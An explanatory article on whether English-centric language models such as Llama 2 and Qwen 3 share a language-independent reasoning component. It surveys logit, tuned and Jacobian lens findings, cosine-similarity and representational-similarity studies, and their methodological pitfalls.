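# Do English-Centric Language Models Reason Independently of Language?

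## What a universal reasoning component would be, and how to tell

Large language models are programs that produce text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Most are English-centric, which means that most of the text they learned from is in English. They still answer questions, solve arithmetic problems and draw logical conclusions in dozens of other languages, including some that barely appear in their training text.

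One possible explanation is that such a model has a universal reasoning component, a part of its computation that makes the same inferences whatever language the problem is stated in. Another is that it relies on language-specific patterns, computations that work only when the input or output has the words, script or constructions of a particular language. A model could have both, so the practical question is how much it relies on each, and for what kinds of problem.

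### From text to hidden states

A model first cuts its input into tokens, which are whole words or pieces of words from a fixed list. In Llama 2, a family of models that Meta released in 2023, the list has 32,000 entries and favours English. In *Do Llamas Work in English?*, Wendler, Veselovsky and colleagues (2024) translated a set of simple words that are single tokens in English. Only 13 percent of the Russian translations and 43 percent of the German ones were also single tokens.

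The model turns each token into a vector, a list of 4,096 numbers in the smallest Llama 2 and 8,192 in the largest. It then passes the vectors through a stack of layers, between 32 and 80 of them depending on the model's size. Each layer computes an update for every token and adds it to what was already there:

new hidden state = old hidden state + update (from the hidden states of this token and all earlier ones)

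A hidden state is the vector the model computes for one token at one layer. Hidden states have the same length at every layer, so researchers can compare states from different layers, or copy a state from one run into another. After the last layer, the model multiplies the final token's hidden state by a stored vector for each of the 32,000 vocabulary entries. This gives every entry a score, and a standard formula turns the scores into probabilities. The model picks a token, appends it to the text and repeats the process.

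Training adjusts the numbers inside the layers so that the token that really came next in the training text gets a higher probability. The survey *The Multilingual Mind* (Ghosh, Datta and colleagues, 2025) defines the probability of a text as the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the tokens before it. This objective has no term for reasoning or languages, so a model gains nothing directly from solving a Swahili problem by the same method as its English counterpart. If a shared method exists, it exists because it helped with prediction. It plausibly would help, because a model with little Swahili text to learn from can do better by reusing what it learned from English.

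A model can make inferences inside its layers, before it produces the next token, or in a reasoning trace, the text it writes before its final answer. Most of the dispute is about the form of the computation inside the layers, which can't be seen by reading the output, as the language of a trace can.

### How lopsided the training text is

Llama 2 is still the usual example because Meta published the language shares of its training data. English accounts for 89.7 percent, German for 0.17 percent and Chinese for 0.13 percent. Another 8.4 percent has no identified language, partly because it includes program code. Swahili falls below the list's 0.005 percent cutoff. Even a small share can be a lot of text. Meta trained Llama 2 on two trillion tokens, and Wendler and colleagues put the Chinese part at about 2.6 billion.

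Developers have since disclosed less about their training data. *What Carries Forward?* (2026), a study of what developers disclose about training, gives Llama 3.1 a score of zero for language composition because Meta described a tool for identifying languages but did not report the share of every language that makes up at least 1 percent of the text. Takase and Honda (2026), in *Toward LLMs Beyond English-Centric Development*, therefore estimated the shares from the models' output. They had each model generate 100,000 texts from an empty prompt, identified the language of each text, and assumed that the language shares in the output mirror those in the training data.

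| | English (%) | Chinese (%) | German (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common Crawl (a large public crawl of the web) | 43.0 | 4.1 | 6.4 |
| Llama 2 (published figures) | 89.7 | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| Llama 3.1 (estimate) | 92.3 | 2.6 | 0.3 |
| Gemma 3 (estimate) | 74.9 | 3.1 | 1.4 |
| Qwen 3 (estimate) | 73.4 | 22.8 | 0.3 |

For Llama 2, the method gave rank correlations of 0.77 and 0.80 with the published shares. These confirm the order of the languages better than the percentages, so the estimates are rough. But the estimated English shares are far enough above English's 43 percent share of the web to support calling the models English-centric. Qwen 3, from the Chinese company Alibaba, is English-centric by this measure but is also strong in Chinese, which matters when an experiment finds it using Chinese internally.

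### One problem in two languages

*Learning When to Translate for Multilingual Reasoning* (2026) contains a school math problem in Swahili with an English translation. Two sisters have adopted 7 kittens from an animal shelter, and their family's two cats have just had kittens too. Patchy had three times as many as the sisters adopted, and Trixie had 12. How many kittens does the family have now?

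A solver has to do four things, which researchers try to keep apart.

1. Understanding. The solver turns the words into quantities and relations: 7 adopted, Patchy's litter equal to three times the adopted number, Trixie's equal to 12, and a request for the total. The two versions have almost nothing in common here. Swahili has "watoto wa paka", literally "children of a cat", for kittens, and "mara tatu" for three times.
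2. Recalling facts. This problem needs next to none. If the sisters had adopted "one kitten for each day of the week", the solver would also have to retrieve the number seven, and a model might manage that in English and fail in Swahili.
3. Inferring. Three times 7 is 21, and 7 + 21 + 12 = 40. This step is the same in both languages.
4. Expressing the answer, as "40 kittens" or "watoto 40 wa paka".

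The split combines two existing ones. *Why Do Multilingual Reasoning Gaps Emerge in Reasoning Language Models?* (Kang, Hwang and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes understanding, reasoning and generating a response. *Large Language Models Are Cross-Lingual Knowledge-Free Reasoners* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2024) separates recalling facts from knowledge-free reasoning, which needs only what the prompt states. The combined split is a way of sorting errors, and a model's layers may not divide along the same lines.

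Strictly speaking, the claim that a model has a universal reasoning component is only about inferring. A model could share its inferring step perfectly across languages and still do badly in Swahili. In the kitten problem, for example, one model took Patchy's litter to be three times Trixie's 12, which makes 36, and so answered 7 + 36 + 12 = 55. The arithmetic was right, but the model had misread the problem. It raised many doubts about the Swahili wording in its reasoning trace but left them all out of its final answer.

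### Three hypotheses, two of which fit together

*Do Multilingual LLMs Think In English?* (Schut, Gal and Farquhar, 2025) states three hypotheses about the "space" in which a model operates. Each point in this space is a possible hidden state, and nearby points tend to stand for similar things.

- The English-centred hypothesis: the model works in a space centred on English, or on whichever language dominates its training.
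- The language-agnostic hypothesis: the model works in a space that belongs to no language.
- The input-language hypothesis: the model works in a different space for each language, and the language of the input determines which.

Schut and colleagues argue for the English-centred hypothesis, partly because English words tend to appear in the intermediate layers before the model writes their French or German equivalents. They count Wendler and colleagues as support for the language-agnostic hypothesis. But Wendler and colleagues had also found English in the middle layers, and concluded that the model works with "concepts that are biased toward English". The two groups gave different labels to much the same finding.

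They could do so because one hypothesis is about whether the hidden states lie close to English, while the other is about whether the same computation serves every language. Similarly, a company with branches in forty countries may use one accounting system for all of them and keep its accounts in dollars.

Schut and colleagues' experiments fit this picture. They took the hidden states for "the capital of Canada" in English and in Dutch and assumed that each was the sum of a part for Ottawa and a part for the language. If so, blending the two states should leave the Ottawa part intact and mix only the language parts. When they blended facts in this way, accuracy was roughly between the levels for the two languages, and the models tended to answer in English. These results suggest that the languages share a representation of the fact, with a bias towards English, though the models were recalling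 facts rather than making inferences.

They also argue against a universal space. If the space were universal, they reason, adding a steering vector to the model's hidden states to push it towards a topic should work about equally well whichever language the vector came from. But vectors made from English text worked best, even for output in other languages. This is evidence against a language-neutral space, but it is consistent with a shared component whose code leans towards English, since English examples would then give the cleanest version of that code. *Large Reasoning Models Are (Not Yet) Multilingual Latent Reasoners* (2026) likewise reports that the layers behave very consistently across languages while converging on an English-centred pathway.

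So the main alternative to a universal component is the input-language hypothesis. One piece of evidence for it comes from *Under the Shadow of Babel* (2025), which found that when models process sentences about cause and effect, the weight they give to different earlier words follows patterns specific to each language. It is less clear whether the inference itself also depends on the language, because languages put causes and effects in different places in a sentence. A model that reasoned about causes the same way in every language would still have to give weight to words in different positions.

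### Two claims that sound alike

"The model thinks in English" and "the model relies on surface patterns of English" are different claims that are easy to confuse, and evidence for one is often used as evidence for the other. Suppose a model converts the Swahili kitten problem into hidden states that resemble those of the English version, and then works out the relations correctly. It thinks in English in a loose sense, but it need not depend on English phrasing. A model that multiplies whenever the text contains the word "thrice" does depend on English phrasing, and it will fail if the problem instead says "for every kitten the sisters adopted, Patchy has had three".

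Researchers test the two claims differently. They examine a model's hidden states to find out whether it works in something close to English. To find out whether it relies on English wording, they can work entirely in English, rewording a problem without changing its logic and checking whether the model's answer stays the same.

A model may use the same process in every language and still reason poorly. The rule "add up all the numbers in the problem", for example, works on easy problems but fails on this one, in both Swahili and English. *Tracing the ongoing emergence of human-like reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) found that models handled if-then statements in very similar ways in Catalan, English, Italian and Spanish, although as a group they did not match people's responses. People also make mistakes with if-then statements, so the mismatch alone doesn't show bad logic. It does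 show that we can't judge how well a model reasons from its consistency across languages.

*Reasoning as Pattern Matching* (2026) uses a stricter standard, role-filler independence, which requires a relation such as "north of" to work the same way whatever places it connects. Models' causal reasoning often fails to meet this standard, and people's does too, to some extent. If reasoning requires role-filler independence, a model could share everything between languages and still have no universal *reasoning* component. The definition used here requires only that the component do the same inferential work in every language, whether or not that work is sound.

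### What a universal component predicts

Ghosh and colleagues require a multilingual model to be consistent, so that equivalent premises lead to equivalent conclusions in every language. This requirement is reasonable, but it applies only to the model's answers. A model with ten separate reasoning routines, one for each of ten languages, would meet it if all ten were good. To tell whether a model has one shared routine or ten separate ones, researchers need predictions about the model's internals and how it learns.

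The most obvious prediction is that equivalent problems should produce similar hidden states at the layers where the component operates, but it is hard to say how similar they should be. Martins and Dunn (2026), in *Where Are Language-Specific Features Represented in Multilingual LLMs?*, took 400,000 sentences from European Parliament proceedings, each in Portuguese, Spanish and French, and averaged the hidden states of each sentence in a small model, Llama 3.2 1B. At the first, middle and last layers, 98 or 99 percent of sentences lay closest to the average for their own language. Martins and Dunn conclude that language dominates content at every layer, but the test can't quite show that. All three averages come from translations of the same sentences, so content cancels out, and any consistent difference between the languages will sort the sentences correctly even if it is small. The result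 does rule out layers from which language has vanished. That is compatible with a universal component, because a vector of 2,048 numbers has room for both the language and the problem. Finding no common part at any layer would be much stronger evidence against a universal component, although the measurement might have missed a common part that took up only a few dimensions. High similarity may mean only that the texts share a topic.

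If the component is shared, its intermediate results should also be exchangeable between languages. To test this with activation patching, an experimenter could run a Swahili version of the problem with 8 adopted kittens, so that Patchy has 24, and copy the hidden state that carries Patchy's number into an English run with 7 adopted kittens. The English answer should change from 40 to 43 (7 + 24 + 12). Success is strong evidence for a shared component, because it shows that the rest of the English computation can use what the Swahili run produced. Failure is harder to interpret, because the experimenter may have picked the wrong layer or token, or there may be no matching position to copy into, since languages split words into different numbers of tokens. Repeated failure at every plausible position would be a serious objection if the same exchange works between two English problems.

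If a model has a universal reasoning component, practising a type of problem in English should make it better at the same type in Arabic without any Arabic practice, because both languages use the component that the practice changed. If the skill does not transfer, the model may reason separately in each language, or it may just be bad at Arabic. Hu and colleagues found a case in which weakness in the language limited transfer. Llama 2 and Mistral, another open model, both transferred logic and arithmetic skills poorly from English to Arabic and Hebrew. Versions of these models with extra training in the target language did much better, and the transfer rate for Hebrew passed 95 percent. Successful transfer is not conclusive either, because a shortcut can transfer as easily as a sound method.

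If a model has a universal reasoning component, its accuracy should be about equal across languages once it has understood the question. In one test by Kang and colleagues, placing a correct English translation at the start of the reasoning trace raised Qwen3-4B's accuracy on Swahili problems from 29.3 to 88.0 percent. This suggests that understanding was the main obstacle. It is weaker evidence that inference is independent of language, because the model could reason from the English translation. A gap that remained after such help would suggest language-specific inference only if recall and the wording of the answer had been ruled out as causes.

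The last prediction is that a component that works on relations should handle unfamiliar surface forms, such as invented words, renamed objects or unusual notation, once the model has worked out what they stand for. A model that fails may not have understood the new forms. If it can restate the problem correctly but still can't solve it, its inference probably depends on familiar wording. This dependence may not be specific to English, because a model can depend on familiar wording in every language it knows. Testing for a specific dependence on English would require comparing equally unfamiliar problems across languages.

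## Reading a model's intermediate layers as words

Nobody can tell by looking at the numbers in a hidden state whether it stands for a Chinese word, an English word or no word at all. After its last layer, a model uses the hidden state to score words. A lens applies a version of this step to earlier layers, turning each intermediate hidden state into a ranking of words. When the top words are English while the model is working on a Chinese text, this can seem to show that the model thinks in English, and much of the dispute about English-centric models started from such readings.

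### The logit lens

The simplest lens is the logit lens, which dates from 2020 and needs no training. It treats an intermediate hidden state as though it had come out of the last layer:

word probabilities = softmax(W × norm(h))

Here h is the hidden state, and norm rescales it to a standard length, as the model does after its last layer. W, the unembedding matrix, is the table of stored vocabulary vectors. An entry's score, or logit, is high when the hidden state points in the same direction as that entry's vector. Softmax raises e (about 2.72) to the power of each score and divides each result by their sum, so the probabilities add up to 1. An entry that scores 2 points more than another therefore gets about 7.4 times the other's probability.

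Wendler and colleagues prompted the smallest Llama 2 model to translate the French word "fleur" into Chinese. The last layer correctly ranked 花 first. But in intermediate layers the top word was "flower", although the prompt contained no English.

### English in the middle layers of Llama 2

To find out how general this was, they ran three tasks on all three sizes of Llama 2. In the translation task, the prompt listed four words with their translations and a fifth without one. In the repetition task, the model only had to copy a word. In the last task, it had to fill in a missing word, such as "ball" in a sentence about soccer and basketball. Each prompt had one obvious next word, so the team could track the probabilities of the correct word and its English counterpart from layer to layer.

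This comparison only works if a token clearly belongs to one language. The token "an", for instance, is common in English, French and German, so finding it in a middle layer would not identify the language. Wendler and colleagues therefore began with Chinese words that are single tokens in Llama 2 and have single-token English translations. When they extended the list to German, French and Russian, they excluded every word that began with the same token as its English counterpart. They excluded the French "photographier", for example, because both it and "photograph" start with the token "photo", so "photo" in the lens output could have meant either word. They kept 139 Chinese, 115 Russian, 104 German and 56 French words.

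The largest model, which has 80 layers, went through three phases when it translated into Chinese.

| Layers | Uncertainty about the next token | Token energy | Language of the likelier word |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–40 | about 14 bits | about 20% | neither |
| 41–70 | 1–2 bits | about 20% | English |
| 71–80 | low | rises to 30% | Chinese |

An entropy of 14 bits is close to the maximum of about 15, at which all 32,000 tokens are equally likely, while 1–2 bits is like a choice between two to four equally likely tokens. Token energy measures how much of the hidden state affects the word scores. A typical vocabulary vector would score 100 percent.

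So even in the English phase, most of the hidden state points in directions that barely affect the word scores. The logit lens doesn't reveal these directions, but later layers can use them, for instance to track the context or the target language. Wendler and colleagues therefore think that Llama 2 first assembles the meaning of its input, then works in a "concept space", and finally picks a word in the target language, rather than translating the input into English words and starting again from there. In their account, the concept of a flower is distinct from the English word, but the lens shows "flower" because the concept lies closer to the vector for "flower" than to the one for 花. They attribute this to the much larger share of English in the training data.

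The pattern was much the same for German, French and Russian, and for Mistral 7B. It even appeared in translation into Estonian, although only one of the 99 Estonian words was a single token. The clearest exception was copying Chinese words, where the probability of the Chinese word rose as early as that of the English one. Since all the Chinese words were single tokens, Wendler and colleagues suggest that the detour through English shrinks when a language has tokens of its own. Estonian doesn't fit this explanation well, because copied Estonian words also overtook their English counterparts in the intermediate layers, though hardly any were single tokens. It may matter more that a model can copy a word without processing much of its meaning.

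Copying or translating a word doesn't require the kind of inference the kitten problem does, and filling in a missing word requires little of it. These results are about how Llama 2 represents the meaning of a word it is about to write. They don't show how a model works out from 7 adopted kittens that the litter had 21.

### Whole sentences and other models

Schut and colleagues applied the logit lens to freer writing. They had each of four models generate 720 sentences in Dutch, French, German and Mandarin, then checked whether an English equivalent of each word appeared in the intermediate layers. GPT-4o graded the closest English candidate from 1 to 5, and the team counted a word as passing through English if the grade was 4 ("a close synonym") or higher. They checked 100 of these grades by hand.

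| Model | Main training languages | Mandarin words that passed through English |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 27B | English | 71% |
| Mixtral 8x22B | 5, all European | 69% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 8, without Chinese | 55% |
| Aya 23 35B | 23, with Chinese | 41% |

The average across all four languages was 68 percent for Mixtral and 55 percent for Llama 3.1. Schut and colleagues think that training on more languages makes a model rely less on English. That fits the two ends of the table but doesn't explain why Mixtral and Llama differ in French and German, which both models learned well. Schut and colleagues also suggest that smaller models rely more on English because they have less room for separate representations. But size can't be the main factor, because Aya is half the size of Llama 3.1 and passed the fewest words through English.

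Nouns and verbs often appeared in English first, while prepositions, articles and conjunctions rarely did in Llama 3.1 and Aya. When Llama 3.1 continued a French sentence about a boat on a lake, the lens showed "water", "lake" and "sun" before the model wrote the French words, but it showed no English for "du" or "le". In a Dutch sentence, "growing" appeared several tokens before the model wrote the Dutch word "kweken", so the model may have selected the idea well before the word.

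This suggests that the models settle what to write about in something close to English and handle the grammar in the output language. However, part of the contrast could come from the scoring. French "du" means "of the", so it has no single English word to match. Words spelled the same in both languages, such as Dutch "water", can't count as evidence for either language. The instructions to GPT-4o were also loose, allowing "how" to count as a close synonym of Dutch "waarop", which means "on which".

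Grammatical words don't always bypass English, either. *Language Defaults Before Content* (2026) used the logit lens to measure the total probability of English function words when the source language was English and the target was Nynorsk, a written form of Norwegian. That probability rose from about 1 percent at layer 16 to 47 percent at layer 22, then fell to 3 percent by layer 33. The English source may explain some of this, but the result makes it hard to treat the contrast between content and grammar as a general rule.

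### Lenses that learn from a text corpus

The logit lens assumes that a direction in the hidden states means the same thing at every layer. *Weight Tying Biases Token Embeddings Towards the Output Space* (2026) points out that this is often false. The documentation for the *Tuned Lens* software package explains that a layer may rotate, shift or stretch the representations it receives. The assumption fails badly in BLOOM and GPT-Neo, two older open models for which the logit lens gave no plausible predictions, according to *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023).

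A fitted lens deals with this by first moving the hidden state into the last layer's coordinates. It uses a map T, which researchers estimate from a collection of texts, the fitting corpus:

word probabilities = softmax(W × norm(T(h)))

In the tuned lens, T multiplies the state by a matrix and adds a constant vector. Researchers train a separate T for each layer to make the lens's prediction as close as possible to the model's final prediction.

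The tuned lens's training makes hidden English harder to find. If a middle layer has an English-like state and the model goes on to write Chinese, the training rewards a map that turns that state into a prediction of the Chinese output. Wendler and colleagues avoided the tuned lens because it would "optimize away" what they were trying to measure.

In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026) similarly objected that the tuned lens tended to skip ahead to the answer when a model worked something out without writing it down. Their alternative, the Jacobian lens, which Anthropic published in July 2026, gets its map by measuring how small changes in a hidden state affect the states at the last layer. For a single text, these effects form a Jacobian, a square table in which each number gives the change in one coordinate of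 the final state per unit of change in one coordinate of the intermediate state.

A Jacobian from one text mixes the model's general tendencies with the peculiarities of that text. Gurnee and colleagues therefore average over many:

J = average of ∂h_final(t′) / ∂h(t)

The average runs over every position t in a text, every position t′ from t onwards, and 1,000 prompts that resemble pretraining text. Because the average includes later positions, the lens picks up words the model might write later, as well as the next one. The reading is softmax(W × norm(J × h)). If J is the identity matrix, which leaves the state unchanged, the result is the plain logit lens. The two lenses agree closely in the last several layers, but the Jacobian lens gives readable words at earlier layers where the logit lens doesn't.

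Gurnee and colleagues used the lens on a Chinese prompt that asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 for the opposite of 小 ("small"), and the model answered 大 ("big"). In the intermediate layers, the lens showed the English words "big" and "bigger" alongside the Chinese answer, and the word "Chinese". They concluded that the model in some sense "thinks in English" and separately represents the language in which to answer. They also changed the Chinese answer by replacing the English words' directions with others, which, unlike a lens reading, is evidence that those directions affect the answer.

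The lens can also follow inferences longer than finding an opposite. For (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, it ranked 21 highest, then 42, then 49, at successively later layers of Claude Opus 4.5. This is close to what a reader would want to see for the kitten problem, but digits are the same in English and Chinese text, so intermediate results like these don't reveal the language of the calculation.

### One hidden state, two languages

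In *Sparse Readout Prism*, He, Shen and colleagues (2026) tested whether the text used to fit a lens affects which words it produces. They fitted one Jacobian lens on 100 English web texts and another on 100 Chinese ones, then applied both to the same hidden states from 80 prompts. One prompt stated in Chinese that the capital of China is Beijing and left the capital of the UK to be filled in. At layer 26 of Qwen3.5-9B, the English-fitted lens ranked "London" first, and the Chinese-fitted lens ranked the Chinese word for London, 伦敦, first.

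To see how much of this came from the texts' language and how much from simply using different texts, He and colleagues fitted two lenses per language on Ministral-3-8B, a model from the French company Mistral. The table shows how often the lenses agreed across the 80 prompts.

| Ministral-3-8B | Layer 22 | Layer 26 | Layer 28 | Layer 31 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English and Chinese lenses: different top token | 100% | 85% | 66% | 64% |
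| Two English lenses: different top token | 8% | 1% | 1% | 4% |
| Two Chinese lenses: different top token | 10% | 6% | 2% | 5% |
| English and Chinese lenses: same dominant feature | 44% | 78% | 76% | 66% |

A second English–Chinese pair gave nearly the same figures. On Qwen3.5-9B, the English and Chinese lenses disagreed on 51 to 80 percent of prompts, depending on the layer. English and German lenses disagreed on up to 87 percent, so lenses can disagree even when their languages share a script. For 39 of the 80 Qwen prompts, the most frequent script across layers was Latin with one lens and Chinese with the other. Two researchers using different lenses could therefore have reached opposite conclusions about the model's internal language.

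Some of these differences might shrink with more text. Fitting on 300 texts instead of 100 made the split between scripts less frequent, but the top tokens differed about as often as before. Gurnee and colleagues used about 1,000 prompts, a scale He and colleagues did not test. The method also matters, since a Jacobian lens and a simpler regression-based lens fitted on the same English texts ranked different tokens first on 49 to 92 percent of Qwen prompts.

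The last row of the table comes from breaking the vocabulary vectors down into features that several entries can share. A word's score is then the sum of each feature's contribution, plus a small remainder. In the London example, the same feature contributed most to both "London" and 伦敦. When the English and Chinese lenses ranked different tokens first, the dominant feature was still the same in about 60 percent of cases on Ministral and 44 percent on Qwen.

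So the two lenses often decode the same content into different languages. At the earliest layer tested, their tokens and features both matched least, so they may have been picking up different content there. The whole pattern of contributions had an average similarity of about 0.70 between English and Chinese lenses, on a scale where 1 is a perfect match. Two Ministral lenses in the same language reached at least 0.98, and different concepts stayed below 0.10. The language used to fit a lens therefore changes more than the label, but much of the content stays the same.

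*A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens* (Ostrow, Qian and colleagues, 2026) provides a likely reason. It shows that an average Jacobian need not resemble the Jacobian of any single text, because the average favours directions whose effects are large and consistent across contexts. Pushing a middle layer towards the idea of London will usually make the model more likely to write "London" in English text, but should favour 伦敦 in Chinese text. An average over English texts would therefore include the later layers' tendency to express ideas in English, and the lens would apply that tendency even to a state from a Chinese prompt.

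### From English words to English thought

The argument that English tokens show English thought requires two inferences, one from the words to the hidden state and another from the hidden state to the computation. With a fitted lens, the first inference can fail. If one lens decodes a state as "London" and another decodes the same state as 伦敦, the language of the top word depends partly on the lens. Gurnee and colleagues' fitting prompts resembled pretraining text. If those prompts were mostly English, we would expect to see the English "big" in the Chinese prompt even if the state represented bigness in no particular language.

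A made-up example shows how little the top word may reveal. Suppose a feature for the city adds 10 points to the scores of both "London" and 伦敦, and the rest of the state adds 1 point to the English word and half a point to the Chinese one. The lens ranks "London" first, with about 1.65 times the probability of 伦敦, but 10 of its 11 points come from the shared city feature. A lens that gave 伦敦 one more point would rank it first, and the same state would appear to be in Chinese.

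For many purposes, a simple remedy is to count a word and its translations together. *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026) used a Jacobian lens to detect when Qwen3-8B treated a statement as false. The lens, fitted on only 24 texts, produced words in both English and Chinese, so the study counted 15 English and 35 Chinese words for falsity and error as signs of the same concept. This identifies the concept without determining which language it is in, which is enough for asking whether languages share a reasoning component.

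Even if a lens correctly shows that a hidden state lies near English, we learn little about the computation. Gurnee and colleagues found that a small set of lens words never accounted for more than 10 percent of the variation in the hidden states. The rest may hold much of what the model uses to work out relations and quantities. A model could also represent every intermediate result in an English-like form but use different routines to compute it from Swahili and from English. Lens readings can't rule this out because they show only what a state contains.

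### Whether the plain logit lens escapes

Both Wendler and colleagues and Schut and colleagues used the plain logit lens, which has no fitting corpus, so the English in their readings can't have come from one. The lens gives only one reading for a given model and hidden state. Wendler and colleagues' finding is correct as a statement about geometry, because when the reading is "flower", the state has a larger dot product with the stored vector for "flower" than with the one for 花.

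But the plain lens also has a reference point, which is the model's output vocabulary. Training on mostly English text shaped the vocabulary vectors and the layers that feed into them, so the training corpus has some of the influence on the plain lens that a fitting corpus has on a fitted lens. The vocabulary also limits which words can appear. A concept with its own English token can appear as a whole word, while the Russian word for it may appear only as a fragment. Wendler and colleagues allowed for this by adding up the probabilities of all the tokens that could begin the right word, but a fragment may still match a concept less well than a whole word.

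Because the lens assumes fixed coordinates, the first half of Llama 2 may also hold plenty of content that the lens can't decode, even though it shows no language there. English may then appear first because English output needs the least further conversion, not because the model has just begun to think in English.

The plain lens does not produce English for every model. He and colleagues applied it to Qwen3.5-2B as the model read the opening of *A Tale of Two Cities* in English. After "It was the best of times, it", one middle layer ranked 最差 ("worst") first. On the same sentence, the lens showed the English word "worst" in Ministral. Each token drew on separate groups of features for the superlative and for "bad", so the two models seem to have predicted the same idea, though the lens showed it in different languages. *Cost of Reasoning in non-English Languages* (2026) likewise reports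 many Chinese tokens in Qwen-3 on English science questions, and mostly Japanese tokens in a model that reasons in Japanese. However, it treats the logit lens as only suggestive evidence.

These results are evidence against the idea that the lens itself makes models look English. They also make it harder to treat the top word's language as the language the model thinks in. By Takase and Honda's estimate, Qwen 3 was trained mostly on English, so it would be odd for the model to translate English questions into Chinese to think about them. Some of the Chinese may be noise. One layer before "worst", at the same position in the Dickens sentence, the top token meant "also China". If Qwen's vocabulary has many Chinese entries, the lens will often show one of them when a state matches no word well. A fair test would compare the rate of Chinese tokens with the rate such mismatches would produce by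 chance.

Checking the logit lens against another method gives better support for a real English default. *Language Defaults Before Content* reports that the lens showed Latin-script and English tokens rising from layer 16, and Cyrillic and Chinese ones only from layer 24. Activation patching, which doesn't require turning states into words, gave mostly the same pattern on the same prompts. This default concerns the language in which the model expresses its answer, and a model could have it whether or not it reasons in anything like English.

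## Comparing hidden states, neurons and features across languages

A lens matches a hidden state to vocabulary words, so its output depends partly on the vocabulary and partly on how researchers built the lens. Comparing hidden states with each other avoids both problems. If the kitten problem produces similar states in Swahili and English, the model represents the two versions similarly, whichever vocabulary word is closest to each state. It is harder to decide how similar two states must be for the similarity to be meaningful.

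### Cosine similarity and its baseline

The most common measure is cosine similarity, which compares the directions of two vectors and ignores their lengths:

cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (|a| × |b|)

The dot product a · b of two vectors is the sum of the products of their matching coordinates, and |a| is the length of a. The cosine is 1 for vectors that point the same way, 0 for perpendicular ones and −1 for opposite ones.

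Suppose each hidden state in a model consists of three numbers. The first is 5 for every text. The second is 1 for English and −1 for French, and the third is 1 for topic A and −1 for topic B. An English text on topic A has the state (5, 1, 1), a French text on topic A has (5, −1, 1), and an English text on topic B has (5, 1, −1).

| Pair | Cosine | Cosine after subtracting (5, 0, 0) |
|---|---|---|
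| English A and French A (same topic) | 0.93 | 0 |
| English A and English B (same language) | 0.93 | 0 |
| French A and English B (neither) | 0.85 | −1 |

The same-topic pair and the two English texts on different topics both have a cosine of 25/27, and nearly all of that comes from the 5 that every state contains. Without the 5, both cosines drop to 0. A researcher who measured only the same-topic pair might mistake its high cosine for evidence that the model represents topic A almost identically in the two languages.

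The 0 is misleading too, because the English and French texts on topic A have the same third coordinate, but their opposite language coordinates cancel its contribution to the cosine. To see the effect of topic, the researcher needs to compare this pair with one that differs in both language and topic, as in the last row of the table. The same-topic pair's cosine is higher by 0.07 before the subtraction and by 1 after it. A cosine therefore means little without a baseline, and the baseline should match the tested pair in everything except the property of interest.

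Real models have the same problem. *Can you map it to English?* (Ravisankar, Han and colleagues, 2026) explains that hidden states tend to lie in a narrow cone, so even unrelated texts have high cosine similarity.

### The semantic hub study

In *The Semantic Hub Hypothesis*, Wu, Yu and colleagues (2024) compared the last-token hidden states of 5,260 English sentences with those of their professional Chinese translations. The raw cosine similarities were high. At each layer, the team subtracted the average similarity between mismatched English and Chinese sentences. Translations were still more similar than this baseline, most clearly in the middle layers.

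The study's name comes from a theory in neuroscience that one region of the brain, the hub, combines information from vision, hearing and other sources. Wu and colleagues propose that a language model similarly maps different kinds of input into a shared space, computes there, and converts the result back. They add that the shared space should be partly readable in the words of the language that dominates the training text.

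They tested this second claim with the logit lens. When Llama 3 read Chinese Wikipedia, the English translation of the next word was more probable than the Chinese word from about layer 17 to layer 31. In Baichuan 2, a model trained mostly on Chinese, the middle layers were closer to Chinese even when the text was English. BLOOM, whose training text was fairly balanced, had no clear intermediate language, but the logit lens works poorly on BLOOM, so this result may be due more to the lens than to the model. In the cosine test, which doesn't use the lens, translations were closer than non-matching sentences in BLOOM too. So a model can represent translations similarly even when no one language dominates its training.

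Translations mention the same people, places and numbers, and a non-matching sentence usually doesn't. High similarity could come from these shared details rather than from the way the sentence relates them. Wu and colleagues tested for this in English by comparing sentences such as "Eleanor sold Evelyn the cake" with a formal notation for who sold what to whom, and with the same notation after swapping the two names. The correct notation was still closer to the sentence, although BLOOM did little better than chance. The same control would be useful between languages. An experimenter could compare the Swahili kitten problem with an English version in which Patchy and Trixie had exchanged litters.

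Another of their experiments comes closer to testing inference. They compared sums in numerals with sums in English words, and found that "5+3" was closer to "two plus six" than to expressions with a different value. Neither expression contains an 8, so the model may have computed the value. But expressions with equal values also tend to contain numbers of similar size, as 41+7 and 43+5 do, which could explain some of the similarity.

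Wu and colleagues also tested whether the shared space affects the output. A steering vector made from the English words "Good" and "Bad" changed the sentiment of Llama 3's Spanish and Chinese text about as well as one made from words in the text's own language. In equations such as "4=1+3", they used English number words to steer the model from 3 to 2. When the steering was strong enough, the model wrote "2" and then added "+1" in more than 90 percent of cases. They interpret the "+1" as evidence that steering changed the model's reasoning. That is doubtful, because the 2 was already in the model's context and the model may simply have completed the equation. The experiment does show that states from English words can change which numeral a model writes.

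### Comparing patterns of similarity

Representational similarity analysis (RSA) compares languages indirectly. For each language, a researcher makes a table of the similarity between every pair of problems, then correlates the tables. If the kitten problem resembles other multiplication problems more than geometry problems in both Swahili and English, the tables will tend to agree. Because RSA never compares a Swahili state with an English one, it can be used on systems that have nothing in common internally. *A flexible behavioral method for measuring human and artificial intelligence alignment* applies RSA to people and language models by asking both to rate how similar pairs of words are.

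This flexibility makes RSA a weak test of whether languages share a component. A model could keep Swahili and English in separate sets of coordinates, arrange the problems identically in each, and still get a perfect RSA score. Later layers might then need a different routine to process each set.

Comparisons of arrangement need a baseline, as cosines do. In *The Score Is Not the Structure*, Rahbar (2026) trained models to arrange sentences the way brain scans of people reading them were arranged. The training raised the similarity score from 0.10 to 0.34. But when Rahbar broke the match between the scans and the sentences and repeated the training, the score still reached 0.31.

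*The Reasoning-Like Capabilities of Large Language Models across Different Languages* (Stolle, Yu and Huang, 2026) applies RSA to problems from the Cognitive Reflection Test, which have a tempting wrong answer. In the best-known one, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Many people answer that the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5. The team gave problems of this type to Qwen 2.5 in four languages, both as everyday scenarios and as plain mathematics, and repeated the work with Gemma and Llama models.

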